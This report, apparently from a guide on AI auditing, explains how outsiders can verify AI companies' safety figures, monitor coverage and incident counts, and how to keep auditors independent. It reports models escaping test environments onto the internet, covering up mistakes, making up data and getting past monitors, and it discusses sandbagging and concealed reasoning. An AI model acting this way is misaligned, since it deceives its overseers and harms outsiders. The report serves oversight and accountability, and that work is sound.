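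Irregular adds that neither party then needs to trust the other with its confidential information. Both must still trust the chip's maker and the software that controls what leaves the enclave. Anthropic has worked on the same technology to protect its customers' data (*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, 2025).

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations in enclaves, using Nvidia's H100 chips and PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials covered only small systems that were not in production. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties also had to be online at the same time, which is awkward for a test that lasts days.

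An enclave can also produce a signed record, called an attestation, of what it ran. The chip calculates a hash of the software and model it loads and signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. An auditor who finds the expected hash knows that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, unless someone has tampered with the chip or stolen the key. To confirm that customers get the same model, the auditor would also need attestations from the servers behind the product. Brundage and colleagues expect hardware attestation only at AAL-4, where inspectors would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

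A cryptographic commitment takes much less work. The custodian of the held-back prompts can commit to them by publishing a hash, and a company can do the same with its model. The company publishes a hash of the weights when it runs its safety tests, and an auditor with access to the released weights checks that they give the same hash. A match proves that the weights are identical, but it doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters, which need their own commitments.

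A hash alone doesn't hide a number that has few possible values. If a company commits to a failure count between 0 and 5,000 by publishing its hash, anyone can hash all 5,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The company should instead hash the count together with a long random number and reveal both later. An auditor and a company could use such commitments to exchange a forecast and a real failure rate without a third party to hold them. Both would publish their commitments before either revealed a figure. A party with an embarrassing figure might refuse to reveal it, so the contract should specify what happens if one does.

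A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that the model behind a published commitment produced a particular answer, without showing anyone the weights or relying on a chip maker. The auditor can check the proof independently. Like an attestation, though, it doesn't show that customers get the same model.

The obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs require. If each proof took ten minutes (an invented figure), proving the answers to 12,000 prompts would keep one machine busy for 83 days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before companies could use them reliably at scale. An auditor who receives such a proof should ask how large a model the method has worked on and how long it took. For now, on-site work and commitments are more practical for a leading model.

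### When the auditor is the weak point

An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target for attackers, and METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026.

In March, someone stole a key from a server that a METR researcher had set up privately and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, which kept the damage small.

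In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, a flaw in one of METR's public tools left some unpublished data accessible. The data was supposed to come only from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly stored some sensitive outputs with it. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and added alerts for unusual spending.

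METR had published its careful confidentiality rules a month before the first incident. It also had an outside accountant's opinion on its security controls, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Neither would necessarily cover a server that an employee sets up privately. Hurel and colleagues assign each protection on their list to the developer or to both parties jointly, and none to the evaluator alone, but METR's experience suggests that evaluators need some duties of their own.

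The tests can also endanger outsiders. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July began in or around a test environment run by Irregular, where models had internet access they should not have had. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident with its own models at Irregular. It also described the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test more realistic. The institute noticed the unauthorised activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

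Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The conditions apply to organisations that test these models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should normally disconnect the test environment from the internet, check its isolation before every evaluation, and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Every prompt must state what is off limits, and a live monitor must stop any run that breaks those limits.

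OpenAI had not gone as far by 4 August. It had announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, but had not yet set out finished requirements.

Anthropic's conditions include a live monitor that has to read the model's reasoning, so the tester needs access to the chain of thought. They also include telling the model to stay off the internet, which may change how it behaves. An auditor should therefore treat the new instructions and controls as a change of protocol.

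## Auditing the safety figures that only the company can count

Outsiders can estimate from public conversations how often a product fails, but only an auditor who reads the company's own logs can check the figure it publishes. A hypothetical company reports harmful content in 0.12% of last month's 10 million conversations. Its filter flagged 20,000 conversations, and its staff judged about 12,000 of them harmful. The arithmetic is correct, but the company counted only harmful conversations that its filter caught, so an audit has to find out how many the filter missed.

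### Fixing the definition and checking the records

The auditor first writes down what the company counted. "Harmful" could mean that a user asked for something dangerous, that the model supplied it, or that the user seemed to be at risk. A conversation could be a single exchange or three weeks of messages in the same window. Some users may be missing from the count. When OpenAI compared its forecasts with real traffic, for example, it left out business accounts and temporary chats. The definition is clear enough when two people can apply it separately to the same 100 conversations and mostly agree.

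The auditor then checks that the log contains every conversation the definition covers. It may be missing conversations that users deleted, those from a region with its own servers, or those from a few days when the logging software failed. The total should roughly match a count that another part of the company keeps for another purpose, such as billing. The auditor can also have 200 conversations through ordinary accounts during the month, then look for them in the log. If all 200 are there, the log is probably missing less than 1.5% of similar conversations.

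A company can leave out records by accident. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The filter needs a similar check, because it may not have worked for the whole period. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor should ask for daily flag counts for each category and look for sudden drops.

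### Drawing and labelling the sample

The company must not be able to choose which conversations the auditor reads. One way to ensure this is for the company to fix the full list of conversation numbers and give the auditor a hash of it. The auditor then supplies a random number, which a program uses to pick the conversations. If the company knew the random number before fixing the list, it could arrange the list so that the program skipped awkward conversations.

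A single random sample of 5,500 conversations would contain only about 11 that the filter had flagged. The auditor therefore draws two samples, 500 from the 20,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 from the other 9,980,000. The auditor then mixes the two and removes the flags, so that the readers don't know which conversations were flagged.

The readers also need the whole conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro removed entire rows. Sheahan notes that the failure would have been hard to detect if the user had not run the macro and complained. A reader who saw only the model's answer might have judged it acceptable.

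AI judges can read far more conversations than people can. OpenAI has used them on millions of conversations from users whose settings allow it. Sheahan compared three judges with human experts and found that GPT-5 rated the severity of problems more accurately than o3, which did better than o1. But problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic. Because almost every real conversation is harmless, false alarms would make up a larger share of a judge's flags there.

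Mistakes by the auditor's readers matter for the same reason. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as harmful, they would produce two or three false cases among the 5,000 unflagged conversations. A second person should therefore reread every conversation the first reader marks as harmful, without knowing which sample it came from.

### Recomputing the figure

The readers find 300 harmful conversations in the first sample and 5 in the second.

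| Group | Conversations | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | 5,000 | 5 (0.1%) | 9,980 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 5,500 | 305 | 21,980 |

The two groups have to be scaled up separately. Dividing 305 by 5,500 would give a prevalence of 5.5%, about 25 times too high, because the auditor deliberately read so many flagged conversations. The correct calculation is

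prevalence = 21,980 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.22%

catch rate = 12,000 / 21,980 ≈ 55%

The estimated catch rate is very uncertain because it depends on only five conversations. With 5 harmful cases in 5,000 unflagged conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed cases runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, or roughly 3,200 to 23,300 missed cases in total. The filter may catch from 34% to 79% of harmful conversations. The error in the 60% matters much less, because it changes the 12,000 by only about 900 either way.

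Reading more conversations would narrow the range. If the auditor read 96,000 unflagged conversations and the rate of harm stayed the same, they would expect to find about 96 cases, and the catch rate would lie between about 50% and 60%. At a minute per conversation, that would take 1,600 hours, or roughly a month for ten people. Concentrating instead on conversations that the filter scored just below its threshold, where misses are probably common, would turn up more failures for the company to study but wouldn't improve the estimate much. If the auditor read 2,500 of the remaining 9.8 million low-scoring conversations and found no harm, the 9.8 million could still include nearly 12,000 harmful ones.

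The company's figure of 0.12% is accurate as the share of conversations in which its filter found real harm, but it is lower than the estimated prevalence of 0.22% because it leaves out the harm the filter missed. Chance does not explain the gap, since prevalence is about 0.15% even at the low end of the range. The raw count of 20,000 flags, or 0.20%, is closer to 0.22% than the company's corrected figure, but only because the 8,000 false alarms happen to nearly offset the 9,980 misses. If the company's next filter flagged 13,000 conversations and caught the same 12,000 harmful ones, flags would fall by 35% with no change in what users experienced.

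### What audits of social media figures covered

Social media companies have published comparable figures for longer than AI companies. Meta estimates how often people see hate speech and other banned content by labelling a sample of the content they view. In May 2022 it released an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which concluded that Meta had fairly stated the metrics in its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and that its internal controls worked. This is useful evidence that Meta had not invented or miscalculated its figures, but EY measured them against Meta's own criteria, so the assessment provides little evidence about whether Meta's hate speech rule covered the right content.

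Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports, released in late 2024, found that several platforms fell short of individual duties. These audits go beyond EY's because the law, rather than the company, sets the standard. However, the law requires platforms to report how much content they removed and how accurate their automated moderation is, but not prevalence, so a platform can pass on its reporting duties without anyone having estimated how much harmful material its users still see.

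### Users in mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains some of the best-known AI figures that only the company can count. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With about 800 million weekly users, this comes to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI cautioned that these were rough estimates and that the groups overlap. The total could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to nearly 3 million, if they barely overlap.

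An auditor would need to keep in mind that these figures count people who showed signs of distress, not failures by ChatGPT. A product could have many distressed users and respond well to all of them. No one can combine these figures with OpenAI's failure rate for GPT-5.4 on self-harm (3.7 in every 100,000 replies) to find how often a suicidal user gets a bad answer, because they count people in a week and the failure rate counts replies.

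OpenAI also reported that its changes had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, but it didn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses. Readers can't work out the starting rate from the test scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, because those scores come from deliberately difficult cases, as Astra's did.

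To estimate the 0.07% to within a tenth of its value from a simple random sample, the auditor would need about 384 true cases, and so would have to read the conversations of about 550,000 users. Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately would reduce the work, but cases the detector missed could then distort the estimate, as in the example. False alarms are just as serious at this scale. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, those errors alone would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. Clinicians should do the labelling, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed, since it is often hard to judge from text alone whether somebody is manic.

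### Counting incidents

By late September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed six recent instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", in which its models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), Axios reported the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and guardrails. Most were not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from them. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

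All of these counts could be correct, because they use different definitions. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. By California's account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes a statement in which Bonta counts the attack as one of "80 known incidents", but someone who counted agents would get hundreds from that attack alone. An auditor has to settle the definition and the unit before comparing OpenAI with another company, or with itself a year earlier.

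California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the "full universe" of incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to its technical and independent reports, and said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Whatever a court decides, outsiders can't check a count of 80 without the list behind it, and the count also depends on how hard the company looks for incidents.

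The choice of denominator can change an incident rate even more than the definition does. Anthropic found three incidents in its first 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious, which made the rate about one in 120 million. Anthropic had good reason to search widely, but the second rate would be misleading as evidence of safety because it includes many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely.

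The wider search first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four successes in four attempts are compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%, and the scan's designers already knew what those four looked like. Random sampling can't show how many incidents the search missed, because events this rare would require an impossibly large sample.

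A second, independent list of incidents is more useful. Reuters notes that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after outside researchers had discovered them, so such lists do exist. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way:

total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

Suppose a company's log contains 60 incidents, and victims and researchers have reported 20, of which 15 are also in the log. The two lists contain 65 distinct incidents. The estimated total is 60 × 20 / 15, or 80, so about 15 incidents are on neither list. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice both lists tend to include the spectacular cases, so the true total is probably higher.

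### The share of agent activity that is monitored

A company that says it monitors "90% of agent activity" might be counting sessions, actions or computing. If 90 of 100 sessions use 10,000 tokens each and the other 10 use a million each, a company that monitors only the 90 shorter sessions covers 90% of sessions but about 8% of tokens. The denominator must also come from a source other than the monitor, such as the records of the servers that run the models, because the monitor's log leaves out activity that never reached it.

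*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside review of OpenAI by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. The two could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen of its staff, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. A main aim was to estimate what fraction of the computing used by internal agents was monitored. They put it at roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). This is a wide range given their deep access, and it leaves roughly 6% to 25% unmonitored. They also found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

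The estimate describes the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now monitors most settings in which it deploys models, including all internal ones where the model uses tools. The July exercise can neither confirm nor refute this, because it did not evaluate the changes that were under way. Anthropic makes a weaker claim. Its filing for a stock market listing acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies use such filings to list everything that could go wrong, so the acknowledgement is good evidence that some activity goes unmonitored, but it does not show how much.

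An auditor needs to know a monitor's detection rate as well as its coverage. If a monitor covers 90% of activity and catches 55% of the misbehaviour it examines, the company detects about half of all misbehaviour. The share could be lower if agents misbehave more when they believe nobody is watching.

OpenAI already collects some of the data an auditor would want for the catch rate. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that lightweight detectors first examine a model's internal activity, and OpenAI then sends a random 5% of what they don't flag to further review. This matches the step of reading unflagged conversations in the worked example. Three problems in the 5% sample would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged material, with a range of roughly 12 to 175. But the next reviewer is another AI model, so the estimate will exclude anything that both it and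 the detectors miss. An auditor could ask for the raw counts and have people read part of the sample. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company also audits its internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents. The auditor could repeat a few of those tests.

### Evidence left out of the public version

Some company claims are judgements that rest on many unpublished figures and examples. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part for METR, using the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such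 harm. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for good security reasons rather than to look better. Either way, readers need to know whether the missing material would make them more or less confident, and only someone who has seen both versions can tell them.

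Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report and did not go through the logs behind it. They could check whether the examples supported the conclusion, but not whether an example was missing from the internal version too. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

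For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also compared the public and internal versions, but found the redactions small and clearly marked. It judged that the only redactions affecting its assessment were those about how much computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had withheld on those points.

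### When the auditor has only the company's word

Some facts are too costly or too secret for an auditor to check. The auditor can instead ask the company for an attestation, a formal statement that something is true (not the signed record that a chip produces, which is also called an attestation). An attestation provides no independent evidence, but a company that might have kept quiet about a problem now has to disclose it or make a false statement. A specific false statement is much easier to hold against a company than a vague reassurance.

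METR uses a list of such statements, which it calls an assurance checklist. It first tried one in its evaluation of GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. For the review of Anthropic's 2025 report, METR asked the company to confirm or deny each item and explain briefly why. Among other things, the items were that

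- nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability;
- the company had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and the company had run monitoring that should have detected this;
- METR knew of every tool or setting that would make the model more capable.

A company that never looked for a problem can truthfully say it has not seen one, so a useful attestation that a problem is absent has to describe the search. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that a report of finding nothing worrying would be more convincing. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on incidents that people had already identified.

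Anthropic had to correct one of its answers. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating ideas out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anybody lied. The people filling in the form probably believed the first answer, but an auditor who accepted it would still have been misled.

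METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who spotted an error could object, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and others privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is very little for a company of that size, and since METR could not publish the answers, outsiders can't check them against their own knowledge.

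Adding a small audit to the checklist would be a cheap improvement. The company would first confirm every item, and the auditor would then pick two or three at random and ask for the underlying records. Because the company would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove, it would have a reason to check all of them before signing.

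## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

A company has less reason to check its answers before signing them if it chooses and pays the auditor and can edit the report. In late 2026 the leading AI companies still control much of the auditing process, including the scope of the work and which employees an auditor may question. Such an audit can still have value, but readers need to know how much influence the company had.

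### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
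| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

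According to ITPro, OpenAI said that public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, and that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. A spokesperson also defended the limits of the assessments in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The concern is fair when the same few organisations work with several competitors.

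Most critics object to the terms of the agreements rather than the choice of assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the four assessors credible and welcomes the work, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements therefore cover evaluation and some verification but leave out a central part of an audit. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

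### Who chooses the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can move quickly and find people who understand its systems. It also has a legitimate interest in who gets access to them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control. A company might reject a known critic and claim the reason was security. To address this concern, the company could let the auditor publish how many people were rejected and on what grounds.

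The company's board, rather than its managers, could choose the auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave a committee of independent directors at each American listed company the job of appointing, paying and overseeing its financial auditor. OpenAI already has a committee that might do this, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access.

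A third option is for someone outside the company to assign the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. An alignment assessment is also much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

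Readers should be suspicious if a company changes its auditor soon after a critical report. American listed companies have to disclose when they change financial auditors, and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. An AI company could promise to make the same disclosures in its contract with the auditor.

### Who pays, and what other business they do together

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

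The history of financial auditing supports the letter. In 2000 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how the firm ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Sarbanes-Oxley then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but companies still pay for their own audits.

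By that precedent, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than its fee. There is no sign that Accenture has softened a finding, but readers can't judge the pressure on it without knowing how much it earns from the evaluation and from the partnership. The two companies could publish both figures.

METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment for its assessments. It does accept free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These can be worth a lot. The credits stolen in March were worth $600,000. METR also depends on the companies' cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If the developer of a closed model stopped cooperating, METR could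 test only what ordinary customers can use.

| Who pays | Argument in favour | Main weakness | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company being audited | The money grows with the work, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor may fear losing a client | One company provides most of the auditor's income, or buys other services from it |
| A pooled levy on AI companies | No single company can reward or punish its auditor | The companies may control the fund together | The fund stops using an auditor after its members complain |
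| Philanthropy | The auditor earns nothing from the company | Grants are unpredictable, and donors may own shares in AI companies | The auditor avoids subjects that its donors dislike |
| The state | It can have legal powers and answers to the public | A government may want its own country's companies to succeed | Officials delay or soften findings for political reasons |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy in which each company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that the levy would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Even $10 million could pay for several audits at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, according to their cost estimates.

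The estimate may be too high, because Koivula and Tlaie based it on the companies' total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, not just their AI spending. A company that rents its computing might pay very little, so a levy should count rent. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but its members are the companies that the fund's assessors would examine. The industry could provide the first money without getting seats on the body that picks the assessors.

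### Who sets the scope

A company can keep a problem out of a report by excluding it from the scope. Fixing the scope in advance is still reasonable, because six people can't examine everything a large AI company does and the company has to prepare the records. In METR's first assessment, OpenAI chose the training run and METR decides what to look for within it. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment.

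Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes another approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. The claim then determines what evidence the auditor needs. For its work at OpenAI, Apollo has four claims to assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
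- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this work as covering training, evaluations and internal deployment. But by early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what Apollo could see. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said that OpenAI was limiting the work to a single part of the training of a single model.

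Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI first planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were open. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell what the limits on access are.

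If Meinke is right, Apollo's results could count against OpenAI's claims but hardly support them. Evidence that this one run rewarded subversion would disprove the first claim. If Apollo found no such evidence, it still couldn't confirm that the claims hold for other training runs, or for what models do when OpenAI's staff use them. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo to report an inconclusive result. That would embarrass OpenAI, but it would be more honest than a report that found no problems and had a sweeping title.

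An audit's conclusion should not cover more than the auditor examined. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a useful safeguard against this. Transluce's staff can ask for more access as they work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

The time allowed also limits what an auditor can examine. Mother Jones reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident at first had only two days on site, though later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

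### Whom the auditor may interview

Auditors also need to talk to staff, because some relevant information is never written down. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo limits confidential conversations to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other.

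An approved list of interviewees protects secrets unrelated to the audit, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on it. But the list also lets the company leave out the people most likely to disagree with it. An auditor can partly correct for this by choosing some interviewees at random from the staff directory and reporting how many the company refused. The company can also let employees contact the auditor privately, as Anthropic did for METR's review of its 2025 risk report. If every interviewee is a manager, or gives the same account in similar words, something has probably gone wrong.

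Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This prevents one person's mistake or grudge from appearing as a finding, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate account of something that was never written down. Apollo may, however, tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

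Interview rules matter little if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

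The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

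Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Even if the company's account is accurate, its employees now know they could be fired for a mistake in dealing with an evaluator, and some will say nothing. A written rule on what staff may tell an auditor would help both sides, because employees could follow it and the company could point to it if someone broke it. Koivula and Tlaie would go further by giving assessors a protected channel to report interference and penalizing companies that retaliate.

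All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and nobody could explain why they had to after Altman's public commitment. The researchers have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but they also know firsthand how it dealt with evaluators.

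### Who can delay or stop publication

A company has the most control over an auditor's report when it has the right to approve it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

Most agreements let the company remove confidential material. For METR's report on risks inside four AI companies, each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Companies might not share such information without this control, but removing material is a problem when it changes the conclusion or when readers don't know that anything is missing. CNA reported that after the test of OpenAI's monitors in July and August, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not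 independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions mattered. However, it can't publish results on internal-only models, which may include the company's most capable ones. The board committee will see those results, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

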